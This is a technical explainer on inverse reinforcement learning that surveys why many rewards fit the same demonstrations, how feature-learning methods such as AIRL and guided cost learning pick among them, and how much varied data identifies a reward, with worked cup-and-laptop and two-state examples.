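The first three rewards are weighted sums of the same two features, so the choice among them would be ambiguous even if a designer supplied the features. The original pair of paths determines only the sum of the two weights, which must be −4. Someone who avoids the laptop, someone who avoids tilting the cup and someone who dislikes both a little all make the same choice between those paths, but they disagree about a path that is far from the laptop with the cup tilted. They disagree even in the same environment, whereas two rewards that differ by shaping would rank this path the same way against another path from the same starting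 state.

If the features are given, a second pair of paths is enough to determine both weights. If the person picks (0.2, 0.8) over (0.8, 0.2) 91.7 per cent of the time, the weight on tilt must be 4 higher than the weight on closeness. Since the two weights sum to −4, the weight on closeness is −4 and the weight on tilt is 0.

A network could represent the last reward in the table, even though it isn't a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. Its extra term is zero for the original pair and adds the same 3.6 to both paths in the second pair, so it predicts the same choices as −4x₁ on everything the learner has seen. But when two paths are equally far from the laptop, it predicts that the person will choose the tilted cup 97 per cent of the time, whereas under −4x₁ the person would have no preference.

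The number of such rivals grows quickly with the size of the description. Even if we know the person's choice probability exactly, each new pair of paths fixes at most one combination of weights. A weighted sum of 30 raw measurements of a scene therefore needs at least 30 different pairs. If the reward may also include squares and products of two measurements, it has 495 weights, and with products of three it has 5,455. A network has no fixed list of terms, and a large enough one can fit every pair in the data and still take almost any value elsewhere.

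A learner that can combine even simple features has many more values to set. Wulfmeier and colleagues describe earlier methods that built new features by joining given yes-or-no features with "and". Ten yes-or-no features need ten weights if the reward is a weighted sum. But those features can describe 1,024 different situations, and a reward that can use every combination may give each situation its own value.

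Measurements from a real scene also tend to change together. As a person guides the arm around the laptop, the joint angles, the height of the cup and its distance from every object on the table all change at once. Bobu and colleagues argue that the more dimensions the raw state has, the more human input a learner needs to tell the candidate rewards apart. They appeal to a standard result of statistical learning theory, that searching a smaller space of possible functions takes less information.

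The way a network learns shows why extra rivals can survive training. In Wulfmeier and colleagues' method, the gradient for the network's parameters θ is

∇L = Σₛ (demonstrated visits to s − predicted visits to s) · ∂r(s)/∂θ

The first factor in the gradient measures how far the current reward is from reproducing the person's movements, and the second passes the correction back through the network. If nobody visits a state, and the model correctly predicts that nobody will, that state contributes nothing to the gradient. Its reward is whatever the network produces after learning about other states, which can be badly wrong with no demonstration to correct it.

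If the person never makes mistakes and the two features are given, we can draw the remaining ambiguity as a wedge. If the person chooses (0.2, 0.2) over (0.8, 0.8), we learn only that w₁ + w₂ is not positive, which leaves half of all possible directions for the weights, a wedge of 180 degrees. If they also choose (0.2, 0.8) over (0.8, 0.2), we learn that w₁ is not greater than w₂, and the wedge shrinks to 90 degrees. More choices can narrow the wedge further but never widen it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses such wedges to measure ambiguity on small grids with two kinds of cell. There is no comparable picture while the features are still changing, because the wedge needs fixed axes.

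### One reward, many sets of weights

Suppose u₁ measures distance from the laptop and u₂ measures how upright the cup is, and a person's reward is 2u₁ + u₂, so their weights are (2, 1). Suppose a learner finds the features u₁ and u₁ + u₂ instead. The weights (1, 1) then give the same reward, u₁ + (u₁ + u₂). If the learner's features are u₁ and 3u₁ + u₂, the weights are (−1, 1). The weight on distance from the laptop is now negative, as if the person wanted the cup near the laptop, although every path has the same reward as before.

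The general rule is short. Put the features side by side as the columns of a matrix U, and let α be the list of weights, so that the reward is Uα. For any invertible d × d matrix M,

(UM)(M⁻¹α) = Uα

For any invertible d × d matrix M, the features UM with weights M⁻¹α give the same reward as the features U with weights α. M has d² entries, so ten learned features leave 100 numbers that behaviour can never determine. Even observing the reward directly would not determine them, because the reward depends only on the product Uα.

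Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) encountered this ambiguity in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* when they tried to recover both features and weights. In one experiment, an agent on a 25-square grid wanted to be at home and at a source of water, and its weights on the two changed over time. Their method recovered rewards that varied in the right way, but infinitely many pairs of features, each with its own weights, would have explained those rewards. To compare the recovered weights with the true ones, they first had to align the recovered features with the true features. They knew the true features because they had built the grid, but someone learning from a real person would not know them.

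The robot chooses the same actions in every environment however the learner divides the reward into features and weights, because its planner uses only the reward. The division causes trouble when people treat the weights as a description of what someone wants. Suppose a user moves the laptop to another room and an engineer sets the weight on u₁ to zero. If the features are u₁ and u₂, the reward becomes u₂, and the robot ignores distance. If they are u₁ and u₁ + u₂, the reward becomes u₁ + u₂, and the robot keeps avoiding the place where the laptop used to be.

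The same problem affects methods that work directly with weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) asks a person to compare trajectories and uses each answer to rule out part of the space of possible weights. The method assumes that the reward is linear in features that are already in place, because its geometry makes sense only in that setting. If the features can change between questions, a region of weight space no longer corresponds to a fixed set of rewards.

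### Why fitting both is harder

When the features are given, the standard way of fitting the weights is a convex problem, so the error plotted over all possible weights is shaped like a bowl. Gleave and Toyer's *Primer* derives the error by taking, for each policy, the randomness of its choices plus the weights multiplied by the gap between its feature counts and the demonstrator's. For any one policy, this sum is linear in the weights. The error at each setting of the weights is the largest of these sums, and the maximum of a set of linear functions is always convex. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also describes maximum-entropy IRL as a convex problem.

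Convexity makes it easier to find a reward that fits, but it does not make that reward unique. In a bowl, a learner that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck in a dip above the bottom, though the bottom may be flat. After the first choice between paths for the cup, all weights that add up to −4 fit equally well, and they form a straight line. The reward −2x₁ − 2x₂ is halfway between −4x₁ and −4x₂ on that line, and it fits as well as they do because in a convex problem, a mixture of two best answers is always another best answer.

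Fitting the features and the weights together is a bilinear problem, because the reward is linear in either one when the other is fixed but contains their product when both can change. Suppose there is a single feature value u and a single weight α, and the data require uα = 1. Then u = α = 1 and u = α = −1 both work, but the point halfway between them, u = α = 0, gives a reward of zero. The loss therefore has at least two separate low regions with higher values between them. Its gradient is also zero at u = α = 0, because changing either variable has no effect while the other is zero, so a gradient-based learner that starts there will never move.

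Shehab, Tercan and Ozay note that bilinear problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Even checking whether an answer is the best among nearby answers can be intractable. The learner also has to choose the number of features, which is unknown. The three researchers avoid the product of unknown features and weights by searching for the rewards directly and looking for structure the rewards share.

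This worst-case result doesn't mean that networks usually fail to fit demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on simulated tasks in which 30 per cent of the demonstrator's actions were random. Their method did about as well as the best existing methods on one benchmark and better on another, where the reward depended on features in a more complicated way. Their framework includes the older linear method as a network with one linear output and no hidden layers.

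A flexible model can also be convex. Without features, the learner could choose a separate number for each action in each state. That is the most flexible reward possible on a finite grid, but it is linear in those numbers, so fitting it is still a convex problem. The minimum is flat in n directions, one for each value v(s) that behaviour leaves undetermined. With a network, training from two random starting points can also end in separate minima, giving two rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well but disagree elsewhere.

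Learning the features also weakens the argument for matching the demonstrator's feature counts. Gleave and Toyer point out that the argument no longer holds for a non-linear reward, although the method still seems to work well in practice. If the true reward is not a weighted sum of the learned features, the robot can match the demonstrator's counts of those features and still earn less true reward than the demonstrator.

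### Does a flexible model cause the ambiguity?

Bobu and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's flexibility. But the rival reward functions fit the behaviour whichever model is used, and a narrow model leaves them out. Which reward functions fit a policy depends on the person and the environment, and the choice of model affects only which of those the learner considers.

If we assume that the reward depends only on the place, the learner concludes that the person who chooses at random between L and R is indifferent. This is right if their true reward is flat and wrong if it is the uneven one, as the jammed door would reveal. The data and the learner's confidence are the same in both cases. The learner reaches a single answer because of the assumption about the reward, not because of the person's behaviour.

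The row with 400 features in the grid table is a starker example. A typical set of 400 features yields exactly one reward for each possible policy, and a different set yields a different reward, so no demonstration in that environment can favour one set over the other. Economists' anchors work the same way, because fixing the reward of one action in each of the 100 squares leaves 400 numbers free, enough to match any behaviour. By contrast, Kang describes a reward that depends only on the state as a real restriction. In the world of L and R, such a reward implies that the odds of choosing the action that leads to L are the same in both places, so someone whose odds differ would prove the state-only assumption wrong.

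A small set of features is therefore easier to test than a network. If ten features reproduce all 400 numbers in a policy, that is good evidence that they capture something about the person, because ten features could not reproduce most policies. A network that can fit any policy doesn't provide this evidence, since it would have fit whatever the person did. Even when the ten features reproduce the policy, the true reward could still be the fitted one plus a shaping term, as it was for the person with the uneven reward.

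Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of a few features rules out most of the candidate rewards. Little changes if the features are only a new description of the state and the reward can be any function of them. This distinction resolves the apparent conflict between the results of Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues and Cao and colleagues' remark that using features instead of states "does not significantly change the problem". Cao and colleagues' own result about linked states also shows how much a restriction on the reward can narrow the candidates.

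Some kinds of ambiguity may be worth assuming away. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes regardless of what anybody does, as the weather does, then no number of demonstrators can identify an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant. People may love or hate the rain, but they can't change the weather to suit their preference. A model without a separate feature for rain would leave out this preference, but its predictions would be no worse as long as nobody could control the weather.

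The claim that flexibility causes ambiguity is partly right. The ambiguity in the weights comes from learning the features, since M has nothing to act on when the features are fixed. And if a designer knows which features matter, replacing them with a network loses that knowledge. A designer who knows that the person doesn't mind a tilted cup can leave tilt out of the model, and the first pair of paths is then enough to set the weight on closeness to the laptop at −4. A network would need more demonstrations to learn that tilt doesn't matter. But if the designer is wrong and the person was avoiding tilt, the same pair of paths will still give a weight of −4, and the robot will keep the cup well clear of the laptop but spill the coffee.

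## How do algorithms that learn features choose among the rewards that fit?

An IRL algorithm returns one reward even when a great many fit the demonstrations equally well, so something in its design has to determine which one. Rawat and Rust describe IRL algorithms as different principles for selecting one reward from those that fit. Designers sometimes state the principle explicitly, as a penalty or a prior, but it can also be a side effect of how a network's parameters are initialized or which states are sampled during training.

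The two paths for the cup show how much depends on the rule. The person's choice between them settled only that the weights on closeness to the laptop and on tilt add up to −4. Three ordinary measures of simplicity disagree about what to conclude:

| Reward | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4x₁ | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| −4x₂ | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| −2x₁ − 2x₂ | 8 | 4 | 2 |

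A learner that penalises squared weights infers that the person dislikes both closeness and tilt a little. One that penalises the number of features uses only closeness or only tilt, but its penalty doesn't favour either. Penalising the sum of absolute weights makes every split between the two equally good. Now suppose an engineer records tilt on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, while the person's behaviour stays the same. The penalty on absolute weights then puts all the weight on tilt. The penalty on squared weights gives, in the old units, −0.8 for closeness and −3.2 for tilt.

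### Demonstrations that win by a margin

Ng and Russell's original proposal was to choose a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This disposes of the constant reward, under which nothing beats anything. In 2007, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, extended the idea to learn features as well. Their planner finds the cheapest path across a map, where cost is negative reward. If c(τ) is the cost of path τ and ℓ(τ) counts the steps on τ that leave the teacher's path, the learner minimises

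(1/n) Σᵢ [c(τᵢ) − min over τ of (c(τ) − ℓ(τ))] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The bracket is zero only when the teacher's path has a lower cost than every other path by at least one unit for each step where they differ. The last term favours small weights.

When the current features cannot achieve this, the algorithm builds a new one. It plans a path using the current costs, but lowers the cost of places off the teacher's path. It then trains a small regression tree to distinguish places on the planned path from places on the teacher's, applies the tree to the whole map, and adds the output as a new feature. Each round raises the cost of the planned path and lowers the cost of the teacher's. Given only an aerial photograph and blurred copies of it, a linear version did little better than drawing straight lines to the goal. The boosted version's first new feature was largely a road detector.

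A tree trained on two paths can use any feature that happens to differ between them. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the boosted method on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. The demonstrator's average speed was 2.41, but the learned policy soon slowed down and averaged 1.07. It mispredicted 27.2 per cent of the driver's actions, against 22.9 per cent for Levine and colleagues' own method, which averaged 2.31. Two rewards can therefore predict individual actions almost equally well and still produce very different driving. When they started the boosted method from a single relevant speed feature, it matched the demonstrator's average speed exactly, but it sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which the demonstrator did not do.

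Margin-based methods also assume something about what people care about. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be zero. This prior fits someone who only wants to reach a particular place, but not a driver who dislikes every minute on the road.

In 2017, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar preference without any features chosen in advance. They begin by fitting a policy with adjustable parameters θ to the demonstrations. If that policy is optimal, no small change in θ can raise the expected return, so the gradient of the return must be zero:

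Σ d(s, a) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s, a) = 0

Here d(s, a) is the discounted number of times the demonstrator takes action a in state s. The condition gives one linear equation in Q for each policy parameter, and the solutions serve as features. Subtracting each feature's average under the policy turns it into a feature of the reward. On the grid of 100 squares with five actions, a policy with 20 parameters leaves at least 480 dimensions of possible Q functions, and even the most flexible policy leaves 100.

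Metelli and colleagues choose among the rewards that fit by fixing the length of the weight vector and looking for the reward under which the return falls most sharply as the policy moves away from the demonstrator's. In a simulated taxi task, a learner trained on this reward improved faster than one trained on the true reward. The recovered reward grades each action by how it compares with what the demonstrator usually does, so it already contains much of the solution, which helps explain the faster learning. Choosing rewards this way can also lead a learner to treat the demonstrator's habits as values. Metelli and colleagues suggest giving a large negative reward to actions that the demonstrator never took. If someone always walks home by one of two equally pleasant streets, a robot with this reward will avoid the other, even when roadworks close the usual one.

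### Few features, joined by "and"

The method Levine and colleagues proposed in 2010 starts from a large collection of simple features and joins the relevant ones with "and". For a driver, a joined feature might be "in the right-hand lane and going fast". Metelli and colleagues describe the method as alternating between finding a reward consistent with the demonstrations, by projection onto the current features, and growing a regression tree that splits up the regions where those features were too coarse. The resulting reward stays constant over large regions and changes only where the demonstrations require it. This preference is sensible for traffic rules, but Bobu and colleagues object that the method doesn't suit continuous states and still needs a person to design the simple features.

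Choi and Kim made the preference for certain features explicit in 2013. In their model, as Wulfmeier and colleagues summarise it, the reward is a weighted sum of composite features, each an "and" of simple ones, and the learner infers the composites and the weights together. A Bayesian learner of this kind scores each candidate by

log P(demonstrations | Φ, w) + log P(Φ, w)

where Φ is the set of composites. The second term is the prior, the learner's opinion before it sees any data. Normally the influence of a prior fades as data accumulate. But if two rewards predict the same behaviour, their first terms are equal whatever the person does, and the odds between them stay at their prior value after a million demonstrations. If the prior makes one reward ten times as likely as another that differs from it only by shaping, the learner will always consider it ten times as likely.

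Wulfmeier and colleagues built a test, Binaryworld, in which the reward is hard to describe with conjunctions. Every cell of a grid is randomly red or blue. The reward of a cell is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the block around it are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The colour of any single cell is a weak predictor of this reward, which depends on the number of blue cells, whereas a conjunction can only specify the colours of particular cells. Describing the reward with conjunctions therefore takes 512 of them, one for each possible pattern, so a method that looks for a few good ones fails. Choi and Kim's algorithm performed poorly on this test.

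### Similar states, similar rewards

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a formula called a kernel says how strongly the values at two points should resemble each other. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used one as a prior over rewards. Their kernel is

k(x, x′) = b exp(−½ Σⱼ Λⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

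where b sets the overall size of the variation and Λⱼ is the relevance of feature j. Two states get similar rewards if they agree on every relevant feature. The algorithm chooses rewards u at a set of reference points, along with the relevances, to maximise

log P(demonstrations | r) − ½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| − penalties

where K holds the kernel values for every pair of reference points and r is the full reward interpolated from u. The second term punishes rewards that jump between similar states, and one of the penalties, Σ log(Λⱼ + 1), pushes the relevance of most features towards zero. On a simulated grid where colours of objects determined the reward, 16 demonstrations were enough for the learned reward to perform as well as the true one.

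The relevance penalty would not resolve the ambiguity in the cup example, though. The penalty is log 3 (about 1.10) for one feature with relevance 2 and 1.39 for two features with relevance 1 each, so it favours using a single feature. But it is the same whether that feature is the laptop or tilt. Levine and colleagues restart the search from random points because it can get stuck, so chance could well determine which of the two the algorithm selects.

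The assumption that similar states have similar rewards fails in Binaryworld. A block with four blue cells has a reward of 1. Five of the nine ways to change one cell's colour produce a block with five blue cells, whose reward is negative, and the other four produce a reward of zero. With a relevance of 1 for each cell, however, the kernel implies that each of these neighbours has an expected reward of exp(−½) times the original, or 61 per cent of it. Raising the relevances reduces this error, but the learner then has to see nearly every pattern. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the Gaussian process needed many more demonstrations than a neural network and produced a reward that was too smooth. Levine and colleagues had anticipated difficulty with rewards that are flat in some regions and change abruptly in others, and offered a kernel that stretches chosen parts of the scale.

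### What maximum entropy leaves undecided

These methods are now mostly out of use. Bobu and colleagues report that researchers moved either to features specified entirely by hand or to deep IRL, which handles inexpert demonstrators better. Deep IRL usually relies on maximum entropy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum entropy settles which policy to infer from the demonstrations, but many rewards can still explain that policy.

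In Wulfmeier and colleagues' method, training maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations plus a weight-decay term, which pulls every parameter of the network towards zero. In each round, the network computes a reward for every state from that state's features. The algorithm then solves for the noisy policy that this reward implies and follows it forward from the start to predict the visits to each state. The gradient given earlier passes the difference between the predicted visits and the demonstrator's visits back through the network as the error.

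A network with one hidden unit is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the reward is α·max(0, u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), each of the two cup paths is a single state, and the starting weights are α = −1, u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = 0.1. The reward is then −0.12 for the path at (0.2, 0.2) and −0.48 for the path at (0.8, 0.8), so the model gives the first path a probability of 58.9 per cent. The person actually takes it 91.7 per cent of the time, so the error is +0.328 on the first path and −0.328 on the second.

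Multiplying each path's error by αx₁ and adding the results gives 0.328 × (−0.2) + (−0.328) × (−0.8), or 0.197, for u₁. The calculation for u₂ is identical because x₂ equals x₁ on both paths, so the two parameters rise by the same amount and the gap between them stays at 0.4. With small steps and no weight decay, training ends at a reward of about −2.36x₁ − 1.64x₂. Swapping the starting values of u₁ and u₂ would have produced −1.64x₁ − 2.36x₂ from the same data. If the person has to choose between a path far from the laptop with the cup tilted and a path near the laptop with the cup upright, one network predicts that they take the first 61 per cent of the time and the other predicts 39 per cent.

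Weight decay slowly removes the gap and moves the answer towards an even split. This makes the result reproducible but not necessarily correct. If the person cares only about the laptop, they take the path far from it 92 per cent of the time, but the network predicts 50 per cent. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that their network overfitted slightly more than the Gaussian process as they added irrelevant features, and they proposed stronger regularisation to reduce this.

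Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, brought the approach to real robot arms, whose dynamics the learner doesn't know. They replaced the sum over all trajectories with samples, and minimised

(average cost of the demonstrations) + log [(1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ)]

where q(τⱼ) is the probability with which the robot generated sample τⱼ. Minimising this lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of samples that currently look cheap. Between updates the robot improves its own policy under the current cost, so that new samples go where the cost is low and any mistakes matter most.

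The cost networks had up to 16,000 parameters and learned from about 30 demonstrations. Finn and colleagues judged that penalising the size of the parameters would not be enough, so they added two regularisation terms based on how cost changes along a trajectory. The first penalises (cₜ₊₁ − 2cₜ + cₜ₋₁)², which encourages cost to change at a steady rate. The second encourages cost to fall throughout a demonstration, on the grounds that people mostly make steady progress towards a goal.

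Both are reasonable for putting a plate in a rack, but they would cause problems with the laptop. Suppose a person doesn't mind where the cup is until it crosses the laptop's edge, so that four positions in a row have costs of 0, 0, 10 and 10. The penalty is 200. A ramp of 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10 has no penalty, although its cost is too high over the table beside the laptop and too low over the first few centimetres inside the laptop's edge. A detour also has to lead away from the goal for a while, and if the cost falls steadily along it, the detour will count as progress.

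On a PR2 robot, the learned cost worked for every dish placement, including new positions. Pouring almonds into a cup was harder. The policy learned alongside the cost succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time, but when Finn and colleagues kept the cost and trained a fresh policy on it, success fell to 34 per cent. They explain that the cost describes the task only near the trajectories the robot sampled, and recommend keeping the policy and discarding the cost when this happens. But the reward was the part supposed to carry over to new situations. With a simpler cost that had no hidden layers, the robot never succeeded at pouring.

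### Removing the shaping

None of these preferences is aimed at shaping. Fu and colleagues deal with it by giving shaping a network of its own. Their algorithm, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, while the learner tries to make its steps indistinguishable. The classifier's probability that a step came from the demonstrator is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

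The network g is the reward, and h is a potential meant to absorb the shaping. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the best possible classifier does no better than chance, so D is one half and f equals log π(a|s). When the randomness bonus λ is 1, log π(a|s) is the advantage of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s).

If the true reward r depends only on the state and every action has a single certain outcome, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives

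g(s) − r(s) + V(s) − h(s) = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)]

The left side doesn't depend on s′, so V − h must be the same at every state reachable in one step from s. If all the states are linked in the sense described earlier, V − h is the same everywhere. Then h is the value function plus a constant, and g is the true reward plus a constant.

The result no longer holds without the restriction on g. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both A and B lead back to S. The true reward is +1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B. A learner that rewards actions could instead give +1 for taking a and −1 for taking b, and it would behave optimally. If the two actions then swap destinations, the learner keeps taking a, which now always leads to B.

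Experiments showed the same thing. On random problems with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward, while the version with action-dependent rewards learned a shaped reward that did little better than random choice after the transitions changed. Fu and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run and then disabled two of its legs. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to crawl forwards and scored 130.3. That was better than copying the old policy, which scored −58.8, but well below the 315.5 from training on the true reward.

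The assumption that each action has a certain outcome matters more than the theory in the paper suggests. Fu and colleagues also state a theorem that any state-only reward producing the right policy is correct up to a constant, provided the states are linked. The theorem as stated doesn't require that assumption. But suppose that in the world of L and R, every action leads to each place half the time. The places are linked, but actions don't affect where you end up, so someone who loves L behaves exactly like someone who hates it. *f-IRL* (2020), a later method that learns a state-only reward by matching how often the demonstrator visits each state, relies on the same argument, so the same caution applies.

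The state-only rule also picks the wrong reward whenever people care about what they do as well as where they end up, as the person with the uneven reward does. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, restricting AIRL to state-only rewards cut its score from 1,839.8 to 891.9, even though the environment did not change. This may be partly because the usual reward for that task includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action.

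### Fixing the reward of one action

Rawat and Rust (August 2026) say that economic problems rarely satisfy AIRL's conditions, because people's actions usually have a price. The recent methods they describe keep the neural networks but drop the rule that the reward depends only on the state. Instead they use an anchor, a device from economics that fixes the reward of one action in each state. Lee and colleagues (2026) used AIRL to study people reading serial fiction, with the text of each chapter as part of the state. They set both the reward for giving up on a story and the value of having given up to zero.

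For that action, f reduces to −h(s), so h(s) is −log of the probability of quitting. Suppose 20 per cent of readers quit at one episode and 5 per cent at the next. Then h is 1.61 at the first and 3.00 at the second. With γ = 0.9, the immediate reward for reading on from the first episode is log 0.8 + 1.61 − 0.9 × 3.00, or about −1.31. If quitting is worth the same at both points, this means readers put up with a dull or expensive episode because they want the next one. But if the first episode ends a storyline and quitting there is worth 1 instead of 0, the true reward is −0.31, and the publisher has misjudged the episode.

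GLADIUS (Kang and colleagues, 2025) also uses an anchor. It trains one network to estimate Q and another to estimate the expected value of the next state, and obtains the reward by subtraction. Kang and colleagues prove that training converges to the right answer if the networks can represent the true functions. Van der Laan and colleagues (2026) relax the anchor from one action with a known reward in each state to a known policy whose average reward is zero in every state. Liang and colleagues (2025) fit a simple choice model to the policy that deep AIRL has learned, to get preference weights that people can read. Those weights depend on the features in the simple model, so its designer has again chosen among the rewards that fit.

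The anchor does not separate features that vary together. If every chapter that ends on a cliffhanger is also short, Lee and colleagues' method can estimate how much readers value each of those chapters, but not how much they would value a long chapter with a cliffhanger. The network will still output a value for the long chapter, but that value depends on the network's starting parameters and penalties, as it did for the cup.

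## How much data, and how varied, does it take to identify the reward?

An algorithm's built-in bias toward some rewards matters only while more than one reward fits the data. More data can rule out some of those rewards, and how the new data differ from the old determines which ones. The table assumes a noisy demonstrator, a known environment and a reward that can be any list of numbers.

| What the learner gets more of | What it settles | What stays open |
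|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations from the same starting states | How often the person takes each action in the states they visit | Shaping, and rewards in states they never reach |
| Demonstrations that reach new states | What the person does there | Shaping |
| Demonstrations in other environments | Shaping, if the environments differ enough | An added constant, and any liking for things nobody can influence |

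### More demonstrations of the same kind

In the earlier example, the person with the cup cares only about closeness to the laptop and chooses between the path that scores 0.2 on both closeness and tilt and the one that scores 0.8 on both. After 100 choices, a learner given the two features can estimate the sum of their weights with a standard error of about 0.6. After 10,000 choices the standard error falls to about 0.06, but the choices still provide no information about the difference between the weights.

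This is because the loss, the measure of misfit that training minimises, is flat along the line of weights that add up to −4. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version for rewards that are linear in given features: two sets of weights predict the same behaviour exactly when the step from one to the other lies in a flat direction. The flat directions are the same everywhere, so moving to another part of the weight space doesn't help. Extra demonstrations multiply the total curvature in every direction, so the curvature stays zero in the flat directions.

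In the other directions, learning is fast. Below, n is the number of demonstrations and |S| is the number of states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with d given features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to d/n if actions have deterministic outcomes and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The mismatch between predicted and demonstrated trajectories also shrinks as 1/n. Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank only as 1/√n or required the demonstrator to cover all the states. If the features are wrong, the weights still converge at the 1/n rate, but to the best available approximation to the person's reward.

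The theorem weights errors by curvature, so a large error in a nearly flat direction counts for little. This can hide how much data it takes to estimate a single weight accurately. Suppose half the choices are between the original two paths and half are between a second pair, and we want to know the weight on tilt with a standard error of 0.5. The weights are identifiable whether the second pair scores (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). With the first set of scores, about 150 choices are enough. With the second, the learner needs about 21,000, because closeness and tilt still rise almost together.

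### Demonstrations that reach more states

Cao and colleagues estimate a person's policy by counting how often the person takes each action in each state. The share of visits to a state on which the person takes an action approaches that action's true probability as the visits accumulate. This works only for states the person visits, and the person may visit some of those rarely.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a simple bound on how long it takes to see them all. The paper's argument supposes that each state the demonstrator ever visits turns up in at least a fraction p of demonstrations. The chance that n demonstrations miss a particular one of these states is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that they miss any of them is at most |S|(1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

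n ≥ ln(|S|/δ) / p

If the rarest of 100 squares appears in 1 per cent of demonstrations, it takes about 760 demonstrations to see every square at least once with 95 per cent confidence. If it appears in only one in 1,000, it takes about 7,600. Each visit shows only one action, so estimating the person's choice probabilities at a square takes even more demonstrations.

If p is zero, no number of demonstrations will be enough, and the demonstrations have to start somewhere else. For example, a researcher could place the robot's arm above the laptop and ask the person to continue from there.

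Covering every state becomes expensive when there are no features to link one state to another. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a learner that wants to estimate the whole feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards consistent with the behaviour. The learner may sample from any state and action it likes. For tasks of H steps with k actions, the number of samples it needs in the worst case is at least of the order of

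(H³ |S| k / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + |S|)

where ε is the accuracy and δ the permitted chance of failure. Once |S| is large, this grows with its square. A grid of 20 by 20 squares has four times as many states as a grid of 10 by 10, so the bound is about sixteen times as high. At the end, the learner has an accurate picture of the ambiguity, but the ambiguity is still there.

### Watching the same reward in two environments

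Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward once we know the policy and the value function. If two people with the same reward act in different environments, or one person acts in both, the formula has to give the same reward each time:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

The learner knows the policies, the discount factors and the transition probabilities. That leaves a set of linear equations, one for each state and action, in the 2|S| unknown values of v₁ and v₂. Cao and colleagues showed that the solution is unique up to a constant if the environments differ in the right way, and Rolland and colleagues turned their condition into one that is easy to check. They stack the coefficients in a matrix with one block of rows per action:

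[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ  −(I − γ₂T₂ₐ) ]

T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where rank is the number of linearly independent columns. The rank cannot reach 2|S|, because adding a constant to the reward changes both value functions but leaves both policies the same.

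The world of L and R is small enough to check by hand. Let the person act once with a discount factor of 0.5 and once with 0.9. There are two states, so the rank has to be 3. Let d₁ and d₂ be changes to the two value functions that leave all the equations true. Then:

- Stay at L: 0.5 d₁(L) = 0.1 d₂(L)
- Stay at R: 0.5 d₁(R) = 0.1 d₂(R)
- Move from L: d₁(L) − 0.5 d₁(R) = d₂(L) − 0.9 d₂(R)
- Move from R: d₁(R) − 0.5 d₁(L) = d₂(R) − 0.9 d₂(L)

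The equations for staying make d₂ five times d₁ at both places. Substituting this into the equation for moving from L gives d₁(L) − 0.5 d₁(R) = 5 d₁(L) − 4.5 d₁(R), so d₁(L) = d₁(R). The equation for moving from R gives the same result. The only changes left are constants, so one of the four dimensions is free and the rank is 3.

This fits the earlier example, where the two people behaved alike at a discount factor of 0.5 but differently at 0.9. At 0.9, the one with the uneven reward headed for L about 60 per cent of the time.

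Any two different discount factors pass the test in this world, even 0.5 and 0.51. But at 0.51 the person with the uneven reward heads for L only 50.25 per cent of the time. Separating 60 per cent from 50 by two standard errors takes about 100 choices, while separating 50.25 from 50 takes about 160,000. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

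Rolland and colleagues point out that errors in the transition probabilities can also mislead, because even a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. They derive a safety margin that depends on the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how far the equations are from leaving a second direction free. In the world of L and R, discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 give a margin of about 0.18 for the error in each transition table, measured by the spectral norm. Discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51 give a margin of less than 0.01.

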